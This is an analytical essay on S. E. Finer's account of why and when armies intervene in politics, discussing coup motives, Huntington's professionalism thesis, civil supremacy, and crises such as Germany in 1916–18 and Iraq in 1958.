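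In Spain, the army used a quarrel over a cartoon to gain power over civilians. In 1905 a Barcelona newspaper published a cartoon that offended officers of the local garrison, and they wrecked the paper's offices. The commanders in Madrid and Seville congratulated them. When the cabinet removed the captains-general of all three garrisons, a coup seemed so close that deputies came to parliament armed. The army demanded that courts martial try all attacks on the army and the nation. The king agreed, and the prime minister resigned.

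The new justice minister offered heavier penalties but wanted the ordinary courts to impose them. The war minister told the Senate that he would wait for the bill and then say "whether the army is satisfied or not". The justice minister resigned, and his successor introduced what became the Law of Jurisdictions, which the officers obtained without firing a shot. The law gave courts martial jurisdiction over insults to the army and left insults to the flag and the country to the ordinary courts.

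In 1917 Spanish officers formed *juntas de defensa*, committees that worked much like trade unions. King Alfonso XIII had been handing out awards and promotions to his favourites, and the officers demanded better pay, fair promotion and respect for seniority. They also asked the government to stop using them against civil disturbances, so the army's corporate interest included staying out of one kind of politics.

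An army can feel strongly about its autonomy without rebelling. French officers of the 1890s were hostile to the parliamentary republic, and their generals controlled promotions with little interference from the cabinet. When civilians questioned the army's conviction of Captain Alfred Dreyfus for treason, many officers thought that his guilt mattered less than the army's right to decide it. But they did not conspire against the Republic, because they also believed in discipline and legality. The government that took office in 1899 abolished the generals' promotion committees and gave their work to the ministry.

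Armies react most sharply when they suspect that the government is creating a rival force. A militia threatens professional soldiers' pride, their jobs, and the monopoly of arms that lets them put pressure on politicians. Civilian governments in Latin America sometimes turned to militias to weaken that monopoly, but doing so was dangerous. General Odría, who seized power in Peru in 1948, accused the president he had overthrown of trying to weaken and divide the armed forces. In Venezuela a few weeks later, Chalbaud claimed that Acción Democrática had wanted an armed militia, a claim Betancourt strenuously denied.

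In 1954 a shipload of arms arrived in Guatemala from Poland, and many officers believed a rumour that President Jacobo Arbenz meant the arms for a workers' militia. They were hostile because they saw communists behind the plan, and indignant because Arbenz, himself a colonel, seemed to be betraying his fellow officers. Some also feared that the communists intended to kill them.

On 18 June a rebel column under Carlos Castillo Armas invaded the country. The communists tried to organise a paramilitary force from the trade unions, but the army refused to arm it. Arbenz ordered his chief of staff, Colonel Díaz, to hand over the weapons. The next day Díaz reported that the officers would not let him, and a day later they demanded the president's resignation, which they soon got. They brought Arbenz down largely by refusing to act. They had another reason to give up on him. The CIA had organised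 and armed Castillo Armas's force, and defeating it might have led the United States to intervene directly, so the militia rumour was probably only part of their motive.

### Personal ambition

Finer observes that military intervention is most common where society is sharply stratified and the army offers one of the few ways to rise. This was true of much of Latin America, the Middle East, South-East Asia and pre-war Eastern Europe. A boy from a poor or lower-middle-class family could become an officer, and might then want to join the country's ruling circles. This gave officers a reason to want power, but these societies also tended to have weak civilian institutions, so ambition may not be why intervention was more common there.

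Finer also points out that military budgets and pay rise sharply after many coups, if not most. He compares this to the gifts that Roman emperors gave the Praetorian Guard, and asks whether soldiers intervene in the hope of such a reward. Some probably do, but a pay rise after a coup is weak evidence of the plotters' motives, because a new ruler who fears another coup has his own reason to keep the soldiers happy.

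Spain's army shows how poor career prospects can make officers restless. In 1912 it had more than 12,000 officers for 100,000 men. By 1931 it had 21,000 for about 200,000, including 690 generals, and took about a quarter of the state budget. Most of the army's money went on officers' pay, leaving it poorly equipped, but there were so many officers that each earned little. They came from middle-class families and had no private income. A single man could live well enough, but a married officer with children often took a second job or bribes. Promotion was slow, and the work was mainly drill, clerking and garrison duty. Finer relies here on the British writer Gerald Brenan, who imagines a captain dreaming of the jobs that come from government and waiting for a general to give the signal.

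The same frustration appeared in Germany, a far more industrialised country. In 1930 a court tried junior officers for spreading Nazi propaganda in the army. One of them, Lieutenant Scheringer, wrote from his cell that officers were turning into "candidates for pensions", and called it a tragedy to spend twelve years in the junior ranks. Hitler, who spoke at the trial, promised a much greater army than they could imagine. To these officers the promise meant both national revival and promotion, since a larger army would need more senior officers.

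In Syria, personal ambition is harder to separate from the army's corporate interest. Finer attributes the coup of March 1949 partly to public mockery of the army after its defeat in Palestine and partly to a rumour that the government intended to cut military spending. He classes the coup as a case of personal interest, but a budget cut threatens the whole army as well as each officer's pay and prospects, so the same grievance could count as either motive.

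The motives for the Syrian coup of 1954 were more clearly personal. It overthrew General Shishakli, a military dictator, so the officers behind it were not defending the army against civilians. Finer attributes the coup partly to envy of Shishakli's new eminence among his colleagues. They also resented and feared his purge of the officer corps, which gave them a practical reason to act before they lost their own posts.

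Junior officers seldom admit to such motives. Finer cites Edwin Lieuwen's judgement that many lower-ranking officers in Latin America who talked of social reform really wanted better pay and faster promotion, but he also refers readers to a writer who took a different view. Outsiders can rarely settle the question, because an officer with poor prospects also has good reason to want reform.

### Thompson's count of coup-makers' grievances

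Finer chose his cases to illustrate the motives he described, so they cannot show how common each motive was. The political scientist William Thompson tried to measure this in *The Grievances of Military Coup-Makers* (1973). He coded 274 successful and unsuccessful coups in 59 countries between 1946 and 1970 by the grievances behind them. According to Kanchanasuwon's *An Empirical Study of the Causes of Military Coups* (1988), Thompson separated "corporate" from "not-so-corporate" grievances.

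Thompson divides corporate grievances into two kinds. Some concern the army's position, including its autonomy, hierarchy, cohesion, honour, political standing and monopoly. Others concern resources, such as pay, promotions, appointments, budgets and general military policy. The not-so-corporate grievances cover quarrels between military factions, changes of personnel and a leftover category that Thompson called a "societal residual". Class and region, which Finer discusses at length, have no main heading in Thompson's scheme. Thompson counts pay and promotion as corporate, but Finer treats them mostly as matters of personal ambition, so the two schemes can classify the same rebellion over a missed promotion differently.

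Thompson found that coups involving corporate grievances succeeded more often than the rest. A likely reason is that soldiers in other units share a grievance about the army's budget or autonomy and so have less cause to resist the plotters, while one faction's grievance gives its rivals a reason to fight. If this is right, the plotters' motive affects their chances of success as well as their willingness to act, and the two conditions in Finer's model are not entirely independent.

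Eric Nordlinger, another political scientist, went further than Thompson and concluded in 1977 that soldiers stage the great majority of coups at least partly to defend or enlarge the army's corporate interests. The words "at least partly" make this claim easy to support. Almost every coup changes something that matters to the army, so an observer who looks for a corporate motive will usually find one.

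In a later article, *Corporate Coup-Maker Grievances And Types Of Regime Targets*, Thompson tested whether corporate motives appear more often in coups against civilian governments than in coups against military ones, as they should if soldiers rebel mainly because civilians threaten the army. Across 229 coups from the same period, he found no statistically significant difference worldwide, and only the Asian coups gave the hypothesis any real support. Military rulers also cut budgets, purge officers and promote their friends, as Shishakli's colleagues discovered, so putting soldiers in government evidently does not settle the army's grievances.

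All these results depend on how well a researcher can identify a motive. *Military Motivations in the Seizure of Power* (Needler 1975) uses both the motives that officers state and those that knowledgeable observers attribute to them. Yukawa and colleagues found that officers seldom state corporate grievances, and Powell and Thyne consider the exact motives of coup leaders "almost impossible to evaluate". Observers can correct for what officers leave out, but their own theories affect their judgment, so one who believes that soldiers are selfish will see a concern for pay where another sees patriotism.

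Interviews can give a fuller account of what individual plotters thought. Donald Horowitz interviewed 23 men who had taken part in the attempted coup in Sri Lanka in January 1962, and published the results in 1980. A researcher can compare these accounts with one another, which is impossible with a single radio statement. But interviews take much longer for each coup, and men who explain a failed plot years later have reputations to protect.

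Thompson's list of events is more reliable than his coding of motives. When Powell and Thyne checked 14 earlier datasets against historical records, they found that 45 of the 215 events they took from his did not meet their definition of a coup. A third of those 45 were fighting by rebels or insurgents. Even so, his list was the most accurate of the 14. Researchers can usually establish whether soldiers tried to overthrow a president and can often agree on the date, but they have no comparable record of what the soldiers wanted.

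Kanchanasuwon tested the causes of coups in 109 developing countries between 1960 and 1985. Many descriptive studies had named the army's corporate interest as an important cause, but it was too hard to measure across countries. Kanchanasuwon instead used "military dominance", meaning how far the armed forces dominate other institutions, and greater dominance was associated with more coups. A dominant army is in a good position to act on its grievances, but the measure does not show whether it has any.

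## What turns a motive into the will to act, and what restrains it

Soldiers with a motive to intervene do so only when a mood moves them to act, and even then certain beliefs and fears may hold them back. Finer explains these restraints largely by arguing against Samuel Huntington.

Mood is the hardest part of the model to document. Finer admits that psychologists had no agreed vocabulary for moods, and that evidence about what soldiers felt exists in only a handful of cases.

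### How a mood forms

Officers always know that they are a group apart from civilians, and Finer calls this awareness the "taproot" of both the motives and the mood. It cannot explain an intervention by itself, because every professional army has it. In many cases, he says, it is enough if soldiers also have a grievance and sense that, at this moment and in this country, nobody can stop them.

The grievance may be political. Finer, for example, attributes Syria's coups and counter-coups between 1949 and 1962 partly to officers' disagreements over foreign policy. The grievance may also be the emotional side of a class, regional, institutional or personal motive, as when an officer comes to resent slow promotion.

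The sense of power fits less neatly into the theory, because an officer who concludes that nobody can stop him is judging his opportunity. Finer counts this judgement as part of disposition and the circumstances as opportunity. The division is defensible, since officers can misjudge their chances, but a change in circumstances can then alter both the soldiers' mood and their chances of success.

In a narrow range of cases, Finer sees a more elaborate pattern, which he thinks almost matches a psychology textbook's account of frustration. Soldiers whose pride is injured feel angry and humiliated, blame civilians, and find reasons why the blame is just. They then make up for the humiliation by punishing those civilians. The injury may be direct, such as a lost battle or public ridicule, or vicarious, when officers feel disgraced by the government they serve.

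### Egypt between 1942 and 1952

Egypt's officers entered the 1940s with a strong sense of inferiority. The public despised their profession, they had won no victories, and British garrisons remained in the country. In 1942 Britain used force to impose its will on the king. According to the Egyptian historian Rashed el-Barawy, whom Finer follows here, the officers took this as an insult to the whole nation. They also resented Britain's refusal to leave after 1945, which they saw as ingratitude.

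The 1948 war in Palestine looked like a chance for the Egyptian army to recover its pride. Instead the army lost, and the government had to accept an armistice. As the soldiers saw it, brave men had fought almost unarmed while senior officers ran the war from comfortable quarters in Cairo, and corrupt people at court had supplied them with defective weapons. When the troops came home, civilians taunted them about their defeat, something el-Barawy says had never happened before. The Free Officers, whose group had barely held together in wartime, regrouped and decided to overthrow the regime, and above all the king. They did so in July 1952.

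The sequence supports Finer because the motive had hardly changed. Nasser and his friends had wanted to purge the state since 1938, but they decided to act only after the defeat. But the defeat also damaged the king's standing with the public, so it may have both angered the officers and improved their opportunity. El-Barawy is also an imperfect witness, since he published his book in Cairo in the year of the coup, when a story of betrayed heroes suited the new rulers. The officers waited more than three years after the armistice, which looks more like patient planning than an outburst of anger.

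Humiliation can turn a motive into the will to act much faster. On 9 September 1922 Turkish troops entered Smyrna, drove out the Greek army and burned the city. Greek officers who had escaped to the island of Chios immediately formed a revolutionary committee. They forced the king to abdicate, tried the ministers and generals they held responsible for the defeat, and executed six of them.

France's army, unlike Egypt's, had a long and glorious history, and the public respected it. But from 1946 its regular officers spent most of their careers in the colonies, and in Indochina they read newspapers from home that attacked the "dirty war" they were fighting. After the defeat at Dien Bien Phu in 1954, General Navarre, who had commanded in Indochina, wrote that the politicians had let communists stab the army in the back. One of Finer's military colleagues thought Navarre was blaming the politicians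 to cover up his own failure. France then gave up Morocco and Tunisia, and in 1956 its paratroopers won at Suez but had to withdraw. By then many junior officers despised their own high command as well as the politicians, and their anger contributed to the revolt of May 1958 that brought down the Fourth Republic.

### Armies that look down on civilians

In Finer's view, how easily an army takes offence depends on its opinion of itself. Some armies are proud but regard civilians as their equals. Serbian officers could fairly claim to have created their country, and they felt disgraced in 1900 when their king married a woman of humble birth and doubtful reputation. Three years later a group of them murdered the couple. In Pakistan in 1958, General Ayub Khan complained that politicians had turned a sound country into a laughing stock.

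Other armies consider themselves superior to civilians, and much slighter affronts can provoke them. In Japan in the 1920s, the political parties cut military budgets and criticised the army in parliament, while the public joked about officers wearing spurs on trams. German officers under the Weimar Republic missed the deference they had enjoyed before 1914, when an officer could punish a civilian who insulted him. General Ludendorff demanded an immediate peace offer in September 1918 but later promoted the story that the home front had betrayed an undefeated army. Spanish officers blamed civilians for the army's own disaster in Morocco in 1921. Finer sees the dictatorship of 1923 as the army's way of compensating for its failure against the Moroccan rebels by defeating Spanish civilians instead.

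The evidence that pride moved officers to act is much better for Argentina than for Spain. In Argentina, the United Officers' Group circulated a manifesto showing its contempt for civilians a month before it seized power in 1943. The manifesto said that civilians would never understand the group's ideals and that their only mission was "work and obedience". For the Spanish rising of 1936, Finer relies on an encyclopaedia supplement that the victors published in 1943. It describes officers who bore a campaign of humiliation "stoically" until duty forced them to act. Finer takes this as unconscious proof of their arrogance, and he may be right. But by 1943 the victors had good reason to write about injured pride whether or not it had moved them in 1936.

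Injured pride alone does not produce a coup. Few officers had more of it than the Germans in the early 1920s. Yet when the government gave their commander, General von Seeckt, emergency powers over the whole country in 1923, he kept the army supporting civilian authority and later returned the powers.

### Huntington's case for professionalism

In *The Soldier and the State*, Huntington attributed such obedience to the work modern officers do. He argued that managing violence is a full-time job that demands special skill and long training. An officer who spends his days organising, training and planning for war has little attention left for policies that do not affect this work, so he leaves politics to the politicians. In his dealings with the government, he only states the army's needs, gives advice and carries out decisions. Huntington thought such officers were a recent development, since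 armies before the French Revolution had relied on mercenaries who followed their paymaster and noblemen who followed their king, even into exile.

Huntington therefore recommended what he called objective control. The Ashbrook Center's *Democracy at Arms* describes it as a bargain in which civilians let the officer corps run military affairs, and the officers in return serve any civilian group that holds power legitimately. Civilians still decide policy and grand strategy. Huntington contrasted this with subjective control, in which civilian groups try to bring the army over to their own side. He had little faith in the law as an alternative. Huntington (1956), in *Civilian Control and the Constitution*, had already argued that the American Constitution, despite its reputation for guaranteeing civilian control, obstructed it in the twentieth century.

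Finer objects to the theory that professionalism keeps armies out of politics, because many highly professional armies have intervened, notoriously those of Germany and Japan. Defenders of the theory could reply that these armies were not fully professional, but Finer argues that this makes staying out of politics part of the meaning of "professional", so the theory becomes true by definition.

Risa Brooks, an American political scientist, makes much the same complaint in *Paradoxes of Professionalism* (2020). She points out that Huntington measured professionalism by the absence of political behaviour, although his theory treats professionalism as the cause of that absence. She also warns that an officer who believes professionals are by definition apolitical may fail to notice when his own actions are political.

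Huntington had considered Germany and Japan. He thought the German officer corps had reached unmatched professional standards before the Nazis corrupted it, and he blamed the political power of both armies on deeper constitutional disorders. Historians can test this explanation because they can examine a constitution without first asking whether the army obeyed. But it weakens the claim that professionalism is decisive. If a professional army stays out of politics only where the constitution settles who commands it, then the constitution, or the officers' acceptance of it, explains much of the army's restraint.

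### How professionalism causes collisions

Finer argues that professionalism itself drives soldiers into conflict with governments. One cause is that officers feel they serve the state and not the ministers of the day, a feeling that also underlies their sense of mission. Seeckt, for example, held that the Reichswehr existed to maintain the unity of the Reich, and that anyone who compromised this unity, from whichever side, was its enemy.

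General Douglas MacArthur made the distinction between the nation and its government explicit in a statement that Finer dates to 1952, after President Truman had dismissed him from his command in the Korean War. He condemned as "new and heretofore unknown and dangerous" the idea that servicemen owed their primary loyalty to those who temporarily held executive power rather than to the country and its constitution. Finer thought MacArthur's own view was dangerous, because officers who separate the nation from its government begin to invent their own version of the national interest and can then easily go on to impose it.

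MacArthur had a point, though, because American officers swear to defend the Constitution, and an officer who owed his whole loyalty to the president would have no ground for refusing an unlawful order. Finer's warning applies most strongly when officers claim to know better than the government what the nation needs, since no law can settle that question. MacArthur also accepted his dismissal, so this view of loyalty did not lead him to defy the president.

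Professionalism also strengthens the army's corporate interest, including the claim that only soldiers can judge military matters. Soldiers may come to see the whole community as a reserve of men and materials, and may tell the government that they can guarantee victory only in certain international situations.

Brooks describes a mild modern case from 2009, when General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the NATO-led force in Afghanistan, pressed for a large increase in troops during President Obama's review of the war. Public advocacy by military leaders seemed to limit the president's choices. Ten years later McChrystal said that he might have done better to avoid controversy and accept fewer troops, but that as a "technician" he had needed the larger number. Finer would class this as influence or, at most, pressure, far short of a coup.

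Huntington's own book may have encouraged such behaviour, although he meant his theory to keep officers out of politics. An Ashbrook Center (2007) assessment reports that many American officers have concluded from the book that military autonomy entitles them to insist that civilians heed their advice.

The last source of conflict is professional soldiers' dislike of acting as police against their own people. They train to fight foreigners, and they tend to accuse politicians of using them for sordid purposes. In Turkey, disgust at the army's role in a series of political clashes helped to cause General Gürsel's coup of 1960. The rebels sang an old soldiers' ballad with the line "Shall brother strike brother?" In Germany, Hitler and Himmler exploited the same reluctance to help persuade the generals not to oppose the creation of the SS, which the generals distrusted as a rival.

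This reluctance does not always make an army more dangerous. Soldiers who refuse to fire on a peaceful crowd have intervened by Finer's definition, but few people would want them to obey the order.

### The Curragh and civil supremacy

Finer concludes that soldiers must also accept civil supremacy, the principle that civilians decide major policy. The generals of imperial Germany and Japan, for example, were excellent soldiers but did not accept this principle. Finer says British and American officers clearly understand that they must obey the civil power.

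Finer's main British illustration is the Curragh incident of 1914, when cavalry officers resigned to avoid fighting the Ulster opponents of Home Rule. He considers it the only British case since 1660 that raised the question of how far a soldier's loyalty extends. By General Gough's account, Sir Arthur Paget, the commander-in-chief in Ireland, told the cavalry officers that their orders came from "the Sovereign" and asked whether they thought he would obey "those dirty swine of politicians". Paget was trying to get the government's orders carried out, but he did so by distinguishing the state from the government, as MacArthur later did.

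General Fergusson, who commanded the 5th Division, kept his doubtful officers in line by telling them that a soldier's first duty was to obey the king and constituted authority. He said officers who refused their orders could hardly expect their men to obey orders to deal with a strike. When the adjutant-general at the War Office asked Gough whether an officer had any right to question an order to support the civil power, Gough replied that he had "none whatever."

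These statements are weaker evidence that the principle survived than Finer suggests. Fergusson's argument about strikes concerns discipline at least as much as civilian rule, so Huntington could have cited it too. Gough was answering superiors who questioned his conduct, and he left London with a written assurance that the government would not use the army to crush political opposition to Home Rule. The cabinet disowned the assurance, and the war minister resigned. Nobody tried to overthrow the government and most of the army stayed at its post, but a group of officers who accepted civil supremacy in principle still narrowed the government's choices.

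In 1873 Chambord, the Bourbon pretender to the French throne, came secretly to Versailles to win over Marshal MacMahon, the president of the Republic. MacMahon sympathized with the monarchists, but his idea of a soldier's duty led him to refuse. Chambord reportedly complained that he had expected a Constable of France, the old title of the king's chief commander, and had met a colonel of the gendarmerie.

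### Fears that hold armies back

Armies also obey because they fear that politics will split them, as Seeckt feared it would split the Reichswehr. In an order of the day in 1923, while he held emergency powers, he told soldiers that it was not their place to know more or do better than their commanders. He wrote that an army united in obedience would always be invincible, but that one the "cancer of political discord" had entered would shatter in the hour of danger.

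Seeckt also feared a civil war in which comrades would have to fire on each other. He predicted that neither side would win and both would be destroyed, as in the Thirty Years' War. He said Germany could survive only by steady work under the laws of the constitution.

Seeckt told soldiers to obey their commanders, and he wanted the army united partly so that it would remain the most powerful factor in the state. He respected the constitution because abandoning it would unleash civil war. These reasons do not quite amount to a belief in civil supremacy, and a general who holds back because of them may intervene once he thinks that the army will stay united and the other side will not fight. Within ten years, General von Schleicher was using the same army's influence against parliamentary government.

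Mustafa Kemal, later known as Atatürk, had a similar fear. In 1909 many officers belonged to the Committee of Union and Progress, the dominant party in Ottoman politics. Kemal told its annual meeting that as long as officers stayed in the party, Turkey would have neither a strong party nor a strong army. He wanted officers to choose between the party and the army, and he wanted a law to keep future officers out of politics. Finer credits this conviction with the army's subordination to civilians in the republic Kemal founded.

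A defeated army may be abolished as well as lose its leaders. In Costa Rica in 1948, José Figueres led a popular revolt against a government that had tried to set aside an election result. After he won, he dissolved the army and replaced it with a police force of 1,000 men, asking why "a group of professional men" should have the right to annul the voters' will. In November 1918, Germany's monarchist generals allied themselves with a socialist government they detested because they feared that the far left might otherwise take power and abolish the army.

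All these fears depend on the risk of failure or bloodshed, so they weaken when a coup looks easy. The dislike of fighting fellow citizens can either restrain soldiers or prompt them to intervene. It helped keep Seeckt out of politics, but it helped bring the Turkish army in.

### What survives of Huntington's argument

Finer's own cases partly support Huntington's theory, which predicts trouble from officers who have little serious military work. The Spanish army, one of the most restless in the book, gave its surplus officers little such work. The French officers of the 1950s are evidence against the theory, because they had been fighting almost continuously for a decade when they turned on their government.

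Later defenders of Huntington mostly do not defend the claim that Finer attacked. Nielson (2012), in *American Civil-military Relations Today*, considers Huntington's book an essential starting point and values its concepts, including the idea of the military as a profession. In *Janowitz and Huntington—Better Together* (2021), Coletta and Crosbie respond to critics who think officers' education relies too much on Huntington's book. In their summary, objective control is the best way to keep military advice frank under political pressure, whichever party is in power. This benefit is real, since generals who owe their posts to a party have reason to tell ministers what they want to hear, but it goes to governments whose armies already obey.

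The American record remains in dispute. The Ashbrook Center's 2007 assessment finds that Huntington's theory does not fit the Cold War evidence and that he was wrong to describe the nineteenth-century army as isolated. Hooker, in *Soldiers of the State*, thinks that academics who see civilian control as dangerously eroded have greatly exaggerated the problem. Hoffman and Schake (2026), in *A Wake for Objective Control*, return to the complaint that military views dominated the Pentagon during Donald Trump's first term, and ask whether this was a crisis or whether the civilians were simply outmanoeuvred or unresponsive. These disputes concern advice and bureaucratic influence, which Finer considered compatible with civil supremacy.

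Huntington and Finer also agree in relying on internal controls. *Military professionalism and civil control* (Larson, 1974) contrasts the external arrangements that the United States set up after 1945 with the internal controls that Huntington and the sociologist Morris Janowitz relied on. Finer's decisive check is internal because it works only if officers believe in it.

In *Right or Wrong?*, Feaver (2025) emphasises a principle close to Finer's. He argues that the main norm in a democracy is that civilians have the right to be wrong, and that this norm strains military professionalism. An officer whose expertise convinces him that a minister is making a mistake must still carry out the policy, and professional skill alone gives him no reason to do so.

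### Whether civil supremacy is also true by definition

Finer's principle is open to the same objection he made to Huntington's. According to Finer, armies that have absorbed civil supremacy do not intervene. If the only evidence that an army has absorbed it is that it has not intervened, his claim is also true by definition.

Finer's quotations do not remove the problem. General Omar Bradley said that control of the United States rested with its civilian institutions, but a general in his position could hardly have said otherwise in public. Finer also quotes President Kennedy, a civilian who could say only what he expected of soldiers. Gough affirmed the principle after his resignation had put pressure on the government.

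Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring what officers believe separately from what they do. Brooks brings together several American surveys that attempt this. In the late 1990s, 28 per cent of veterans who had served at high levels thought it appropriate for an officer to leave the service in protest if a senior civilian asked for something unwise. By 2013 the figure was 63 per cent, and 23 per cent thought an officer should resist carrying out such an order, even at the risk of a court martial. Heidi Urben surveyed more than 4,000 serving army officers and found that a quarter thought it appropriate for active-duty personnel to criticise elected officials publicly.

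These surveys make Finer's claim testable by showing that belief in civil supremacy can vary while soldiers' conduct stays much the same, but they do not confirm it. If nearly a quarter of former senior officers approve of resisting an unwise order and the United States has still had no coup, either the belief need not be universal or something else also restrains the army. Finer's explanation is that the American public is so attached to civilian institutions that soldiers would have little chance of ruling. If he is right, it is hard to know how much of the restraint comes from the officers' own beliefs. Retired officers also risk nothing by approving of disobedience in a survey.

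An army's conduct can be evidence of its beliefs if it comes well before the crisis that the theory has to explain. A review from the US National Defense University's press (NDU Press, 2025) describes two tests proposed by Kori Schake, which are whether the president can dismiss military leaders with impunity and whether the military will carry out policies it disagrees with. According to the review, the US military has consistently passed both. Truman's dismissal of MacArthur is an example of the first. If armies that pass such tests in ordinary times also hold back when a government is weak and unpopular, that would be evidence for Finer that does not depend on his definition.

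Schake's tests may be too easy for established democracies to pass, however. Brooks, in *Civil–Military Relations in Democracy*, notes that open disobedience is rare there, and that civilian control depends on regular oversight as well as on soldiers following orders. A more revealing test would survey officers' beliefs before a crisis in countries where coups are a real possibility. It would also be much harder to carry out, because an officer there who admitted to doubts about civil supremacy might be confessing to disloyalty.

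## Dependence on the army, crises and popularity as opportunities

An officer who wants to remove the politicians still has to judge whether he can. Finer grants that some armies act blindly on their emotions, but he thinks most soldiers calculate first. He also thinks that whether they can succeed depends on conditions outside the army, mainly how much the government depends on its soldiers and how the public regards the army.

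When a government would collapse without the army, its ministers cannot safely dismiss a general or ignore his advice, so he can get his way without moving any troops. In a quiet country, a minister can do either and loses little if the general resigns.

### War and foreign threats

Finer claims only that war is one circumstance that may give soldiers an opportunity to intervene. He concedes that the civil authorities kept control of the military in both Britain and Germany during the Second World War. In the United States, he says, civilians handed the main decisions on strategy to the Chiefs of Staff and gave them a share in running the war economy. He quotes the Secretary of State, who said he had washed his hands of the matter and left it to "you and Knox". The remark is weaker evidence than Finer suggests, because Knox was the civilian secretary of the navy. The American chiefs also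 did not need to threaten anyone, so by Finer's own definition they gained influence without intervening.

In Japan, the armed forces had the final say on all policy from 1937. A Liaison Committee nominally brought politicians and service chiefs together, but it was controlled by its three-man secretariat, in which two officers dominated the third member.

Finer thinks a long threat of war has much the same effect as war. During the Cold War, defence took so much money that it affected the whole economy, and civilian leaders could no longer judge strategy as well as their predecessors had. Nuclear weapons also meant that someone might have to make a military judgement in seconds. These changes made governments defer to soldiers over foreign policy and even some domestic policy, but they did not make it easier to seize a capital.

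### Germany from 1916 to 1918

Germany's high command gained far more than influence. Emperor William II made Field Marshal Paul von Hindenburg chief of the general staff in August 1916, when the war was going badly at Verdun and on the Somme. General Erich Ludendorff became his deputy and did most of the planning. Germans had idolised Hindenburg since his victory over the Russians at Tannenberg in 1914. The Emperor was not fond of either man, but the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, had pressed for the appointment, hoping that Hindenburg's prestige would make the public accept a compromise peace.

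Instead, the generals used that prestige against him. In the autumn of 1916 politicians argued over whether submarines should sink merchant ships without warning, which risked bringing the United States into the war. The Catholic Centre party, whose votes the chancellor needed, declared that he should be guided by the high command's view. In January 1917 the generals and the navy insisted on starting the campaign. Bethmann Hollweg had argued against it, but he gave way and stayed in office. The United States declared war in April.

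In July 1917 a majority in the Reichstag was preparing a resolution in favour of a negotiated peace, and the generals blamed the chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, for letting it happen. The Emperor did not want to dismiss him, but Hindenburg and Ludendorff submitted their resignations, and Bethmann Hollweg resigned the next day. The Emperor replaced him with Georg Michaelis, an administrator he barely knew but the generals found acceptable. The Reichstag passed its peace resolution a few days later. Michaelis agreed to follow it as he interpreted it, which committed him to very little.

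The generals continued to remove people they disliked. In January 1918 they forced out Rudolf von Valentini, the head of the Emperor's civil cabinet, whom they considered a bad influence. That summer the foreign secretary, Richard von Kühlmann, told the Reichstag that military means alone could hardly end the war, and he lost his post within weeks.

Finer calls this period a "silent dictatorship" and attributes it to the generals' indispensability. The Emperor could accept a general's resignation, but he could not explain to a country at war why its hero had gone. The threat to resign therefore depended on Hindenburg's popularity as well as on the war. Neither general took the chancellorship. They ruled through the Emperor's right to appoint and dismiss, and left civilians to answer to the Reichstag.

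German civilians surrendered a good deal to the military, although Finer presents Germany as the case in which civilians tried to resist and says that the American and Japanese civilians "voluntarily surrendered". The chancellor had helped bring in the men who ruined him, and the Centre party had told him to defer to them. In July 1917 several party leaders wanted him gone as much as the generals did. The parliamentary majority that brought him down had no candidate of its own to replace him.

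The same threat failed in October 1918. By then Germany had asked for an armistice, at Ludendorff's own urging, and a new chancellor, Prince Max of Baden, governed with the support of the Reichstag parties. He told the Emperor that his cabinet would resign if Ludendorff stayed. When Ludendorff offered his resignation again, the Emperor accepted it. Germany now needed a government that the Allies would negotiate with, and no longer needed a general who could win the war.

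British ministers had the opposite problem in the same war, because they wanted generals to resign and could not easily make them. For the first six months the cabinet never overruled Lord Kitchener, the field marshal who served as war minister. After his colleagues lost confidence in him, they left him nominally in charge and removed his functions one by one. David Lloyd George had to use similar tactics against Sir William Robertson, the head of the army. He feared that the generals would conspire to install a government that did what the army wanted, but they did not, and Robertson lost his post in 1918. Finer quotes the newspaper owner Lord Beaverbrook, who thought that the previous prime minister, Herbert Asquith, had come close to "a complete abdication of authority" towards the high command. If that could happen in Britain, Finer argues, war must greatly expand soldiers' influence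 everywhere. The British case also shows that a government with a secure parliamentary majority and some patience can take that influence back.

### Overt crisis, latent crisis and power vacuum

Governments also depend on soldiers when they need them as police, and Finer separates three situations in which they do.

In an overt crisis, political groups are ready to use violence and so evenly matched that the government cannot rely on one for support without provoking the others. It lacks solid public support and must depend on force, which in practice means the army. Spain between 1916 and 1923 is one of Finer's two main examples. Opinion there was divided between Catalan separatists and centralists, between the church and its opponents, and between capital and labour. These divisions cut across one another, so a separatist might be a factory owner or an anarchist, and no alliance lasted.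 The philosopher José Ortega y Gasset wrote in 1917 that the country was less a nation than a set of "watertight compartments".

No Spanish government could survive this without the army. The officers' *juntas de defensa*, which had begun by demanding better pay and promotion, installed and brought down cabinets more and more often. Prime Minister Antonio Maura said in despair that those who would not let others govern should do the governing themselves, and in September 1923 General Primo de Rivera seized power. The officers had done much to create the disorder that gave him his opportunity, so in this case the opportunity arose partly within the army.

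Finer's other example, Germany after November 1918, shows how such dependence can begin as a bargain. Friedrich Ebert, who led the new provisional government, and General Gröner of the high command agreed that the army would defend the government and the government would protect the army. The government would feed the troops, bring them home and restrain the soldiers' councils that threatened the officers' authority. In January 1919 the army crushed the Spartakists, the revolutionary left. The republic now depended on an army whose officers mostly disliked it. An overt crisis can give an army great power over a government, but it can also make a takeover risky, because armed and organised civilians may turn on the soldiers if they try to rule.

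Finer considers latent crisis much more common. In such a crisis, a small group rules a population that hates it but is too weak to overthrow it. The army keeps the rulers in place and becomes their master. Finer illustrates this with a July 1937 telegram from an American diplomat in Bolivia, reporting that President Toro had resigned the night before "after army withdrew its support".

Iraq is his fullest case. After 1945 a few sheikhs, landlords and politicians ran the country behind a parliamentary façade. Students, professional people and poor townsmen hated them and had no lawful way to remove them. Riots in 1948 took the police by surprise, forced the government to give up a treaty with Britain and brought it down. The army restored order after the riots of 1952, and during the Suez crisis of 1956 the government imposed martial law before crowds had gathered. Each success made the rulers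 more confident in troops whose loyalty they had not examined. In 1958 troops the prime minister sent through Baghdad overthrew the regime.

Finer named Persia and South Vietnam as surviving regimes that depended on their armies, and wrote that an army in that position could govern whenever it wanted to. South Vietnam's generals overthrew and killed President Ngo Dinh Diem in November 1963, the year after the book appeared. The Shah's army in Persia did not overthrow him in the seventeen years after the book, but during the mass revolution of February 1979 it declared itself neutral and let the regime fall. Finer could tell from his classification that both rulers depended on their soldiers, but not how the soldiers would act.

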